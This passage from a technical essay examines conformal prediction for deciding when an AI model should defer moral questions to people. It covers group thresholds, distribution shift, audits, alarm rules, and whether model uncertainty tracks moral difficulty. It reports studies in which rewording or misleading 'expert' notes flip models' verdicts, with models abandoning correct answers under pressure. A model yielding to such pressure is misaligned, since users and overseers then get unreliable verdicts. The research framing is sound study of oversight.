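for every function $f$ of the description. If $f$ is always 1, this is marginal coverage. If $f$ is 1 for medical cases and 0 for the rest, it is coverage of medical cases. Requiring it for every $f$ is impossible, but an operator can choose a limited family. The same equation also protects against some changes in the mix of cases. If each topic is a group, coverage still holds when medical questions rise from 10% of cases to 30%, provided that the cases within each topic stay the same.

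One version of the method adds some randomness and covers each group at exactly the target rate. The version without randomness can overshoot by up to

$$\frac{\text{number of groups}}{(n+1) \times \text{the group's share of cases}}.$$

With 12 groups and 999 calibration cases, the formula allows coverage to exceed its target by up to 2.4 percentage points for a group that makes up half of all cases. For a group that makes up 10%, it allows 12 points, which is too loose to be a useful upper limit. Exceeding the target doesn't break the guarantee, but it can mean deferring more of the group's cases than necessary.

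### Which groups matter for moral cases

Topic is the easiest way to group cases, because an operator can usually identify it from the description. A separate classifier could assign the topics, but the guarantee for medical cases, for example, would then apply to all the cases it labels medical, including any that are not.

Grouping cases by the people affected would help address the worry that a model treats some people's interests less fairly than others', but case descriptions often leave out who is affected. Grouping also can't fix a prejudice that the labellers share, because a separate threshold for each group only makes the prediction sets include the prejudiced verdicts more reliably.

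Communities of labellers differ from groups of cases because community is a property of the person judging. To calibrate a threshold for each community, the operator needs that community's verdicts on a sample of cases. If a user's community is unknown, the operator can apply the most lenient threshold to everyone. The sets then cover each community's verdicts at the target rate, but the system defers more cases.

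The most relevant group would be the hard cases. An operator could identify them in the calibration set by collecting several verdicts on each case and calling it hard if people split. But the vote share of a new case is unknown when the model has to choose a threshold. Treating every new case as possibly hard is valid, but it means using the most lenient threshold everywhere and deferring many clear cases.

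Difficulty can therefore define a group only if something measurable before the verdict indicates it. Even then, the guarantee covers the cases that the measure flags, which may not match the hard ones. Suppose 20 of every 100 cases are contested, and a measure flags 20 cases but catches only 10 of the contested ones. The 80 unflagged cases then include 70 clear cases and 10 contested ones. This group can reach 90% coverage with 95% on the clear cases and only 55% on the contested ones. Using separate thresholds for flagged and unflagged cases would then have given the contested cases that the measure missed lower coverage than in the original example.

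### Who gets sent to a person

Separate thresholds also change how often the model defers each group. If the contested cases in the first example were a measurable group, raising their coverage from 70% to 90% would require adding the missing verdict to the sets of at least 20% of them, and the model would then have to defer those cases.

*The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off* (2025) measured this effect on six datasets about income, credit, reoffending and bank marketing, each split into two groups by sex, race or age. It reports that, at a 90% coverage target, using a separate threshold for each group cut the average gap in coverage between groups by 26% and increased the gap in deferral rates by 143%, from 5.2 to 12.5 percentage points.

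The evidence that the deferral gap grew is much stronger than the evidence that coverage improved. The deferral gap grew in all six datasets, while the coverage gap shrank in only two, stayed the same in one and grew in three. The averages also don't match the study's results for each dataset, whose unweighted means show a fall of about 6% in the coverage gap and a rise of about 170% in the deferral gap. Group thresholds guarantee at least 90% coverage in each group, not equal coverage, and a small group's coverage can be well above or below the target by chance. In the smallest dataset, on German loan applicants, the coverage gap rose from 3.5 to 5.7 points, and the model deferred 39.1% of one group and 14.4% of the other.

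The study also argues that, under certain conditions, equal coverage and equal deferral rates are incompatible when the groups have different base rates. Different base rates alone do not create this conflict. Suppose people condemn 30% of the acts in one group and 70% in another, and the model's probabilities for the second group mirror those for the first. Both groups then have the same distribution of scores, and so the same threshold and deferral rate. The conflict arises when one group's cases are harder for the model to classify.

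More deferral can protect a group, because a person may catch the model's mistakes. It can also burden them, since someone asking about the care of a disabled relative might wait a day for a reply while someone asking about office manners gets one immediately. Which effect matters more depends largely on how accurate the reviewers are on that group's cases. *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off* includes one simulation in which reviewers were right 85% of the time on the group the model deferred more often and 95% of the time on the other. In that simulation, group thresholds widened the difference in final accuracy between the two groups by a factor of up to 2.2.

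Equal deferral rates therefore seem a poor goal in themselves. If one group's cases are harder for the model, equal rates mean either too little review for that group or unnecessary review for the other. A better test compares how often the final verdicts are wrong in each group and how long people wait for them. Equal coverage isn't a safe goal either. The study cites experiments by Cresswell and colleagues in which people used prediction sets as advice when making decisions. Sets with equal coverage led to larger differences between groups than ordinary sets did.

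Confidence thresholds let through any unfair verdict that the model is sure of, so Lenders and colleagues have the model defer some confident predictions that look discriminatory. Their method first searches for suspicious patterns, such as predicting a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but 40% of other people with one. It then checks whether similar people from a favoured group had better outcomes. If they did, a person reviews the prediction when the model is confident, but the method reverses it without review when the model is uncertain. That last step would be hard to defend for moral verdicts, since a person should see any verdict that is uncertain and possibly unfair.

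### Local bounds on reliability

Another approach accepts some assumptions in return for a statement about cases similar to the new one. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, had three language models debate multiple-choice questions for up to four rounds. After each round, the system finds the calibration cases whose debates looked most similar and calculates a cautious estimate of how often the models were right:

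$$L = \max_k \left[\hat q_k - b_k - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(12/\delta)}{2k}}\,\right].$$

Here $\hat q_k$ is the share of correct answers among the $k$ nearest cases, and $b_k$ allows for those cases being similar but not identical to the new one. The last term allows for chance. The 12 is four rounds times three choices of $k$, and $\delta$ is the probability that the estimate is too high. The system answers if $L$ reaches a chosen level and otherwise continues the debate. If $L$ is still too low after the last round, it defers.

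With $\delta = 0.03$ and 512 cases, the largest neighbourhood used, the allowance for chance is 7.6 percentage points. Even if all 512 answers were correct, the system could certify a reliability of only about 92%. It therefore defers more where similar cases are scarce or the models often get them wrong. It answered only 9% of 756 difficult reasoning problems.

On the four larger benchmarks, the system answered 28% to 84% of questions and got 89% to 97% of those right. The guarantee was much weaker. It limited the share of all questions that the system answered incorrectly to between 22% and 38%, depending on the benchmark. Each limit was higher than the models' error rate when they answered every question, so a system that never deferred would also have met it. A plain confidence threshold, tuned to answer the same share of questions, had an accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of the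 system's.

The bound also depends on which debates count as similar. Wang and colleagues compare debates by the models' average probability for the leading answer and its lead over the runner-up. With two verdicts, the probability determines the lead, so debates are similar if the models are about equally confident in them. A question about euthanasia and one about a broken promise would count as similar if the models were 93% confident in both. If the models are usually wrong about euthanasia at that confidence but right about most other topics, the local estimate of reliability will still be high. Wang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the true reliability is at most 2 percentage points below the average for similar debates. An operator could add the topic to the comparison, but each topic would need hundreds of labelled cases of its own.

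## What if future cases differ from the calibration cases?

The guarantees so far assume that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. People who bring moral questions to a model can break this assumption in several ways, some of which are not visible in the case descriptions.

### Exchangeability and independence

Let $Z_i = (X_i, Y_i)$ be a case description together with its reference label. The calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable if

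$$(Z_1, \dots, Z_{n+1}) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(n+1)})$$

for every reordering $\sigma$, where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that both sides have the same joint distribution. Each case must then have the same distribution as the others, but the cases need not be independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example with two variables, which could be the labels of two cases. The labels differ with probability 3/4, split equally between the two orders, and match with probability 1/4, split equally between the two verdicts. Swapping the cases changes nothing, so they are exchangeable. But if the first label is "wrong", the second is "acceptable" three times out of four instead of half the time, so they are not independent.

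Cases can also be independent without being exchangeable, for example if each user writes without knowing about the others but later users ask harder questions.

An operator can create exchangeability by random sampling. If 10,000 queries have arrived and the operator labels 999 of them at random, the labelled queries are exchangeable with the rest, even if the queries changed over that period. The guarantee then covers a random query from the remaining 9,001, but it doesn't cover next month's queries.

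### What can change

The **mix of cases** can change. In the earlier example, 80% of cases were clear, with 95% coverage, and 20% were contested, with 70% coverage. Suppose people who first tried the system on simple questions return with their real problems, and contested cases rise to half. Coverage falls to

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.70 = 0.825.$$

The model is no worse at either kind of case, but coverage has dropped from 90% to 82.5%. If no set is empty, the share of all cases that the model decides wrongly has risen from 10% to 17.5%.

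**New kinds of case** can appear. If 5% of queries concern a technology absent from the calibration cases, and the model is confidently wrong about all of them, coverage falls from 90% to 85.5%.

**Norms** can change while the questions stay the same. Suppose opinion reverses on acts that make up 5% of cases, and the model used to be confident and right about them. The prediction sets for those cases now contain only the outdated verdict, so coverage falls from 90% to 85%. A test of the case descriptions alone can't detect this, because only the labels have changed. The same can happen if the system is used with a **different population of judges**, such as users in a country whose majority disagrees with the original annotators on some acts.

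### Users who rephrase

Users also choose how to tell their story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested how much this affects models' verdicts on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used another model to write nearly 30,000 altered versions that kept the central conflict, and gave them to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or that there was too little information.

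| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Trivial edits, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| An added persuasive remark | 10.8% |
| The same story from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the same instructions to the system prompt | 22.5% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the changes in verdict after trivial edits to chance, because three runs on the unaltered text did not all agree in 8.3% of dilemmas. But a single run differs from the majority verdict less often than three runs fail to all agree, so the trivial edits probably caused some of the changes. Some of the point-of-view effect may come from the instructions, which the researchers tailored to each format.

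Persuasion did not always work as intended. One narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which gave her anxiety. Three of the four models said no one was at fault. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced the closing question, those three blamed him instead.

A model's verdict was more likely to flip after an edit if its answers already varied. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave each model the same 200 dilemmas 15 times each and measured the spread of its verdicts. The predicted chance of a flip was 15% to 25%, depending on the model, when the verdicts hardly varied, and 35% to 55% when they varied about as much as a 65–35 split between two verdicts. A system that deferred cases with varying answers would catch many fragile verdicts, but far from all.

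Overall, edits to the story flipped the verdict 12.4% of the time, and 58% of those flips changed whether the narrator was to blame. A system with only two verdicts, "at fault" and "not at fault", would have changed its answer about 7% of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be steadier.

The guarantee can hold when wording varies, but it fails if annotators wrote the calibration cases as neutral summaries and users write in the first person. It also fails if the operator changes the prompt after calibration, even if they only move the instructions.

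It is harder to deal with users who reword a case and try again. If each wording has an independent 5% chance of producing a wrong verdict that the user would like, someone who tries five wordings has a 23% chance of getting at least one. The calibration data contain one attempt per case, so they don't reflect the added risk.

### Users who argue

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, gave nine models two-option questions, with moral questions from ETHICS and factual ones from two standard benchmarks. Before the questions, they added a note saying that experts, or most respondents, favoured one option, without giving reasons. The table shows how often the strongest notes changed an answer.

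| Questions | Wrong answers corrected by a helpful note | Right answers abandoned after a misleading note |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% |

Kim and Flanigan call the moral result directional blindness, because the models yielded about equally often whether the note pointed towards the benchmark answer or away from it. But before any note, the models matched the benchmark on only 50.3% of the moral questions, about what guessing would achieve. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, it should yield about equally often in both directions anyway. Chance performance is also surprising on a dataset that leaves out ambiguous dilemmas, and may mean that something went wrong when the questions were converted to two options. The study is therefore weak evidence that models treat moral pressure differently from factual pressure.

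It is better evidence that moral answers change easily. Among moral answers that matched the benchmark and had a probability above 90%, 41.2% changed after a misleading note, compared with 19.3% for factual answers. Before the note, a confidence threshold would have let the model answer many of those cases. Whether the threshold would defer them afterwards depends on whether the model's confidence falls when its answer changes. The models also differed greatly, with GPT-4o changing 13.1% of its matching moral answers and GPT-4o-mini changing 68.2%.

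Prompting changed how often the models yielded but did not make them more selective. When asked to reason briefly first, they abandoned 50.7% of their moral answers, up from 37.1%. Telling them to judge independently lowered the rate to 16.3%, but cut the rate of corrections almost as much.

An operator could limit the problem by having the model judge only the user's first description and sending the case to a person if the user disputes the verdict. The guarantee would then apply to first verdicts, if the calibration cases were also first descriptions.

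### Reweighting the calibration cases

If only the mix of cases has changed, the operator can correct for it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, assume that descriptions have a new distribution but that people would still give the same verdicts on any given description. Each calibration case gets a weight $w(x)$, the likelihood ratio, which is how common such descriptions are now divided by how common they were in the calibration data. For a new case $x$, the normalised weights are

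$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j) + w(x)}.$$

The operator sorts the calibration scores and adds up their weights until the total reaches $1-\alpha$. The score at that point is the threshold. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary conformal prediction.

When contested cases rise from 20% to 50%, each contested calibration case gets a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and each clear one 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Coverage over the new mix is then at least 90% again. The threshold is less stable, because fewer cases do most of the work. A common formula for the effective sample size is

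$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(X_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2},$$

which turns 999 calibration cases into about 640.

This calculation assumes the operator can tell which cases are contested. If the operator can't, a classifier can estimate the ratio by learning to distinguish old descriptions from new ones. If the classifier gives a description a probability $\hat p$ of being new, the weight is $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$. This method requires many new descriptions but no new verdicts.

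Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. With a 90% target, changing the mix of test measurements reduced average coverage to 82.2%. Weighting with the true ratio restored it to 90.8%, and estimated ratios gave 91.0%. But these data had only five features. A moral dilemma written in ordinary language is much harder to summarise, so the estimated ratio could be badly wrong. The ratio is easier to estimate if only the mix of topics has changed, because it then depends only on each topic's old and new share.

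Large ratios can make a bound very pessimistic even when the operator knows them exactly. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one rare kind of case becomes 21 times as common and the frequency of the rest hardly changes. Any bound that scales with the largest ratio treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller, so 999 cases count as about 48, although the formula above gives an effective sample size of about 830.

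Reweighting cannot help with a kind of case that never appeared in the calibration data, because there are no examples of it to weight. It also cannot correct for changed norms or a different population of judges, since both change the verdicts themselves.

### Allowing for gradual drift

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, drop the assumption that verdicts stay the same. The operator chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, usually with more weight on recent cases. They prove that

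$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \alpha - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z, Z^i)}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^n w_i},$$

where $Z$ is the whole sequence of cases and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with calibration case $i$ and the new case swapped. The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the cases are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the weights cost no coverage.

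For independent cases, each distance in the formula is at most twice the distance between the distributions of calibration case $i$ and the new case. Suppose the distance between these distributions grows by one percentage point for every 100 cases between them. With 999 equally weighted calibration cases, the possible loss of coverage is about 10 points, so a 90% target guarantees only about 80% coverage. If each case instead gets 99% of the weight of the one after it, the possible loss is about 2 points and the guarantee is about 88%. This weighting makes the threshold less stable, because the effective sample size falls to about 200.

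The bound is much less useful after a sudden change. When contested cases jump from 20% to 50%, the old and new distributions are 0.3 apart, and the bound guarantees only about 39% coverage, although actual coverage is 82.5%. Barber and colleagues have a tighter version that compares only the nonconformity scores, but the operator cannot calculate either version without knowing how far the distribution has moved, and so cannot use them to certify a system after an unknown change. The formula is mainly a reason to favour recent cases. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach from coverage to other losses, which could include the share of all cases that the system keeps and gets wrong.

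### Adjusting after each error

Another approach is to watch for misses and adjust. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) update the miscoverage level after every case:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target, $\alpha_t$ is the level used for case $t$, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the prediction set missed the label and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.10 and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. The level therefore stays steady at one miss for every nine hits. If misses become more common, the level falls and the sets grow.

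Let $m_T$ be the miss rate over the first $T$ cases. If the starting level $\alpha_1$ is at most one half, then whatever happens to the cases or the verdicts,

$$|m_T - \alpha| \le \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{1-\alpha_1}{\gamma}\right).$$

With the same settings and a starting level of 0.10, the right-hand side is about 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 after 10,000. The bound holds because the level can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set contains every label and cannot miss, and above 1, it is empty and must miss. The changes to the level after misses must therefore balance the changes after hits in the long run.

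Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on predictions of stock market volatility. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the ordinary method's coverage fell during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed close to 90%.

The guarantee applies only to average coverage over time, so a system could satisfy it by returning both verdicts nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time, even though it would then defer every case. A large step size lets the system react quickly to change but makes the level unstable. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes that, under the original theory, the step size should match the speed of the change, which an operator usually doesn't know.

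### Errors on kept cases go unseen

Adaptive conformal inference needs the label of every case, but a deferring system gets human verdicts only on the cases it defers. If the model is confident in a wrong verdict, it doesn't defer the case, so nobody corrects the verdict and the error isn't recorded.

Recalibrating on only the deferred cases makes the problem worse. In the example with a threshold of 0.62, the model defers a case when the probability of "acceptable" is between 0.38 and 0.62, so the human verdicts on these cases also have scores in this range. Suppose the scores are spread evenly over it and the operator recalibrates on them with a 90% target. The new threshold is about 0.596, so the model defers fewer cases. After five such rounds, it defers only those between about 0.46 and 0.54, regardless of how many mistakes it makes on the cases it doesn't defer.

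Adaptive conformal inference fails in a similar way. A deferred case whose set contains both verdicts always counts as a hit, so each one raises $\alpha_t$. With the settings above, 100 such cases raise $\alpha_t$ from 0.10 to 0.15. It keeps rising until uncertain cases get empty sets. Each deferred case then counts as a miss and lowers $\alpha_t$ again. As a result, $\alpha_t$ settles near the point where uncertain cases switch from two-verdict sets to empty ones, and there the model defers almost nothing.

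Reweighting cannot fix this either. The deferred cases include none with a probability of, say, 0.95, so no weighting can make them represent the confident verdicts. User complaints are a poor substitute, because someone who gets a wrong but welcome verdict has little reason to complain.

### Random audits

The remedy is to have people judge a random sample of the cases the system keeps. Suppose a system receives 10,000 cases in a month, keeps 7,000 and defers 3,000. The operator has people judge a random 5% of the kept cases, or 350, which adds about 12% to their workload. They disagree with the model on 14, or 4%. The best estimate is that the model made about 280 errors on the 7,000 kept cases, and the operator can be 95% confident that its error rate on them was below about 6.2%. Some of the disagreements may occur because people don't always answer the same case the same way.

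The operator can also use the audits to recalibrate. Each audited case stands for 20 kept cases, so it gets a weight of 20, and each deferred case gets a weight of 1. The weights add up to $350 \times 20 + 3{,}000 = 10{,}000$, the total number of cases that month. This is the weighting method of Tibshirani and colleagues, except that the operator chose the audit rate and so knows the ratio exactly. People judged 3,350 cases, but the effective sample size is about 700 because the 350 audits carry most of the total weight.

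Audit rates can differ between cases. An operator might audit 20% of kept cases in which the user tries to persuade the model and 3% of the others, then weight the audited cases by 5 and about 33, respectively. Every kept case needs some chance of an audit, and the operator has to set that chance before seeing the human verdict.

An operator using adaptive conformal inference can have people judge a random 5% of incoming cases, whether or not the model would defer on them, and update the level only on those cases. But reaching 10,000 updates would then take 200,000 cases, so the system would react slowly to a change in norms.

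### Deciding when to stop the system

An operator who checks the audits every week needs bounds that allow for repeated checking. An ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate, applied to a fresh sample each week, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing has changed. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) use time-uniform bounds, which hold at every moment simultaneously with a chosen probability. They raise an alarm when

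$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon,$$

where $L_t$ is a lower bound on the error rate since deployment, $U_0$ is an upper bound on the original error rate, and $\varepsilon$ is the increase the operator will tolerate. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta$, however often the operator looks. The test ignores changes that do no harm, such as a new mix of topics that the model handles equally well. It needs true labels for at least some cases, though they can arrive late.

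This alarm requires strong evidence that the system has become worse. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, instead require evidence that the system is still good enough. Their system labels a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound exceeds a limit, the system stops deciding cases and hands them over until the operator fixes the problem. They tested this on image streams, where it almost never kept operating above the limit.

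The choice of rule matters when the evidence is limited. In the audit example, with 14 disagreements in 350 cases, ordinary 95% bounds put the error rate above 2.4% and below 6.2%, and time-uniform bounds would be wider. If the limit is 5%, a rule that stops the model only when the lower bound is above the limit lets it continue, while a rule that requires the upper bound to be below the limit sends every case to a person. The second rule is safer if the reviewers can handle 10,000 cases a month instead of 3,350. If they can't, the operator could audit more cases before deciding. With 1,400 audits and the same 4% rate of disagreement, the upper bound would be just under 5%.

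Audits measure disagreement with the auditors. If the auditors come from the same pool as the original annotators, an audit can show that opinion in that pool has changed, but not that users elsewhere would judge the cases differently.

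## Does a model's uncertainty track moral difficulty?

A confidence threshold sends people the cases the model is least sure about, and operators usually hope these are the morally hard ones. The evidence so far suggests only a loose overlap. Language models often give firm verdicts on dilemmas that divide people, and some have wavered on questions that almost nobody finds difficult.

### What makes a moral case hard

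A moral case can be difficult in several ways. People may disagree about it. One person may hesitate over it or, as the repeated kidney surveys found, give different answers on different days. The stakes may be high. There may also be no correct verdict, because neither option is better than the other.

A case can be hard in one of these ways and easy in the others. Assisted dying could divide a town even if everyone there was sure of their answer. Everyone might agonise over whether to report a friend's crime and still reach the same verdict. Stakes and disagreement can also vary independently. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, give the example of a driver who can either slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. A life is at stake, but the answer is obvious. They count "Should I tell a white lie?" as an ambiguous case, although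 much less is at stake.

In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang describes a hard choice as one where each option is better in some relevant respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Chang argues that such choices can be hard even when we know enough, contrary to what many people assume. The argument uses an example about taste, where the chooser can hardly be mistaken. Suppose you find neither apple pie nor lemon sorbet tastier. If they were exactly equal, adding whipped cream you like to the pie would make it tastier than the sorbet. But you could prefer the pie with cream to the plain pie and still find it neither better nor worse than the sorbet. In that case, the plain pie and the sorbet were not equal, even though neither was better. Chang calls such options "on a par".

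Chang also denies that these choices are hard because the values have no common unit. No unit measures both a lifetime's achievement and a slice of pie, yet the achievement clearly contributes more to a person's well-being. Other philosophers, including John Broome, think that in some hard choices it is indeterminate which option is better. Chang objects that it would then always be reasonable to pick arbitrarily, so the choice would not be hard.

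An article from the University of Oxford applies this account to medical treatment. Relieving suffering, supporting life, respecting parents' rights and trusting medical expertise can favour different decisions about a child. The article argues that people should still deliberate and choose rather than leave the decision to chance, because by choosing they commit themselves to caring about some of these values more than others.

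If two options are on a par, better data will not reveal which is right, and the reference label only records what people chose. Deferring may still make sense even though the reviewer knows no more than the model, because someone has to commit to an option, and that should probably be someone entitled to do so, such as the child's parents. Chang's argument also suggests a rough way to tell parity from a close call. Slightly improving one option should settle a close call, but options on a par would stay hard to choose between.

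Higher stakes call for more confidence before acting. Chang notes that someone who is fairly sure they turned off the kitchen lights can carry on to work, but being fairly sure is not enough if they might have left a baby in the car. Chow's rule accounts for stakes through the loss from an error. If that loss rises from ten to a hundred times the loss from a referral, the confidence required to answer rises from 90% to 99%. But higher stakes need not lower the model's confidence, so a system that uses one threshold for every case will treat equally confident verdicts about life support and table manners the same way.

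### What makes a model uncertain

A model's probability can be close to one half for reasons unrelated to moral difficulty. The training data may contain few similar cases. The description may be ambiguous, such as when it says that someone took a neighbour's car but not whether the neighbour had agreed. Many researchers also estimate the probability by asking the model the same question repeatedly, which adds random error. A model that gives a verdict 80% of the time has about a 12% chance of giving it six times or fewer in ten tries, which would make it look much less sure than it is.

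Scherrer and colleagues developed measures that separate the effect of wording from the rest. They put each question to a model in six forms, combining three wordings with two orders of the options. Let $p_z$ be the model's probabilities for the two options under form $z$, and let $\bar p$ be their average over the six forms. Entropy, written $H$, is zero when the model always picks the same option and highest when it picks each half the time. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

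$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_z H(p_z) + \frac{1}{6}\sum_z \mathrm{KL}(p_z \,\|\, \bar p).$$

The first sum is the average uncertainty when the wording stays fixed. The second measures how much the answers to each form of the question differ from the average, using a standard distance between distributions.

Suppose one model gives each option 50% under every form. Another gives "acceptable" 100% under three forms and "wrong" 100% under the other three. Both average 50%, so a threshold on the average would defer the case for both models. The first model's uncertainty is all in the first term, while the second model's is all in the second term because its answer varies only with the wording. The first term doesn't measure moral ambiguity alone, because thin training data would raise it too.

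In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, two DeepSeek models gave firm verdicts on a debatable case. They consistently favoured a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old, even when the younger patient had five drinks a day and skin cancer in remission, while the older one was healthy and hardly drank. People also tended to favour the young, but they were willing to make exceptions in cases like this. Scherrer and colleagues found the reverse in some models, which were unsure of the obvious answer to questions as easy as the one about the pedestrian. In several cases, this was because the model's choice changed with the wording.

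### From hesitant models to decisive ones

In 2023, most models' uncertainty seemed to track moral difficulty. Scherrer and colleagues tested 28 models on 687 scenarios with one clearly preferable action and 680 ambiguous scenarios without one. Most models chose the preferable action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. But GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2, which were among the most capable models of the time, had clear preferences in many ambiguous scenarios and largely agreed with one another.

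Later models have moved further in that direction. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) reused 302 of the ambiguous dilemmas with 22 models, asking each question 60 times across the same six forms. In each dilemma, one option breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill". Newer models from most developers leaned more firmly towards keeping the rule. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters were within 10 percentage points of an even split on 17% of the scenarios used for this comparison, compared with 6.5% for models with more than 100 billion.

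Sauter and Schirmer also asked 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. In the table, a scenario is near-even if each option got between 30% and 70% of the answers. To measure agreement, they classified the answers to each scenario as "break the rule", "keep the rule" or "ambiguous", and checked how often a model's category matched the group's.

| Respondent | Near-even scenarios | Agreement with people |
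|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 50% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% or less | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% or less | 65% |
| Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B | 50–65% | 30–35% |

The other GPT models and Claude Haiku 4.5 were also near an even split on at most four of the 20 scenarios, compared with 12 for people. Each participant saw one of four versions of a scenario, so only about 33 people answered each original dilemma. Some scenarios were probably misclassified by chance as inside or outside the 30–70 range, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The participants were mostly young Europeans and were told to follow their first intuition, so other groups might divide differently.

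The last row shows that a high rate of uncertainty is not enough. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B looked as undecided as people, but they agreed with people about as often as random sorting into three categories would. Sauter and Schirmer attribute the models' indecision to noise. Their scoring may have added to Llama-2-7B's indecision, because they recorded a probability of 50% for any form of a question to which a model gave no valid answer, and Llama-2-7B refused far more often than the other models.

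A deferral rule uses only the model's probability, so it will not defer a dilemma that divides people if that probability is near 0% or 100%. It could be objected that a group of people will always look more divided than one model, since even very decisive people can split evenly. That is a fair point about whether models resemble people, but it doesn't change which cases the rule defers.

A firm verdict can also depend on details that a user leaves out. In one dilemma, the choice is whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. Sauter and Schirmer added a sentence about preventing further deaths, described the hostages' screams, or made the hostages the reader's own family. Across all the dilemmas, such changes made most models about 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. People shifted by 8 to 12 points. Models that leaned strongly towards keeping the rule shifted about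 as much as the others. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were rarely near an even split on the original dilemmas, yet they often reversed their choice after an addition about consequences or feelings. A reversal need not be a mistake, since these details are morally relevant. But a model's high confidence in its verdict on a two-sentence description is weak evidence that it would give the same verdict if the user told the whole story.

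### Hesitation over a kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* measured disagreement and hesitation separately. It gave people and models the same 14 choices between two patients, who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Each model answered the full set 60 times. Among people, 17.3% of answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6.2% for the models.

This compares disagreement among many people with variation in one model's answers. One person who answered the same questions 60 times might be as consistent as the models, especially since nine of the 14 choices varied only one attribute. The coin-flip option is a better test of hesitation because one person or one model can choose it. People used it at roughly similar rates across the scenarios, while the models almost never used it. Replacing the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient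 deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. Claude 3.5 Haiku hesitated more than the other models but much less than people.

On other kidney choices, the models matched people closely when over 90% of people agreed. When people were divided, most models often disagreed with the majority. The models gave more weight than people did to expected years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, and less to time on the waiting list. The models were also less likely than people to weigh a patient's serious crimes against the needs of that patient's children. Consistent differences in priorities like these lead models to disagree confidently with people, so a confidence threshold will not catch the disagreement.

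Training can make a model hesitate more often, but not necessarily over the right cases. The researchers fine-tuned four models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each. The models began to choose the coin flip, but more than 60% of the time they did so where the person had been decisive. They also missed more than 75% of the choices on which people flipped the coin. A system that deferred whenever such a model hesitated would send reviewers mostly the wrong cases and fail to send more than three quarters of the right ones. Part of the problem may be that one person's hesitation is hard to predict from the patients' attributes. Two simpler methods, trained only on these data, predicted about 65% of all the answers, roughly the same as the best fine-tuned model.

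### Dilemmas from real life

The kidney choices are artificial, but a similar pattern appears in real dilemmas. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used, along with 51,776 verdicts from commenters. They had a model rewrite each story to make it harder to recognise from training data. They then asked each test model about a dilemma as many times as it had human verdicts, and compared the share of "acceptable" answers from the model with the share from commenters.

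When more than 90% of commenters agreed, the models' verdict shares were close to the commenters'. For GPT models, the average gap rose to about 34 percentage points on the dilemmas that split commenters most evenly. Combining several models' answers reduced the gap only to about 30 points. On these dilemmas, even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

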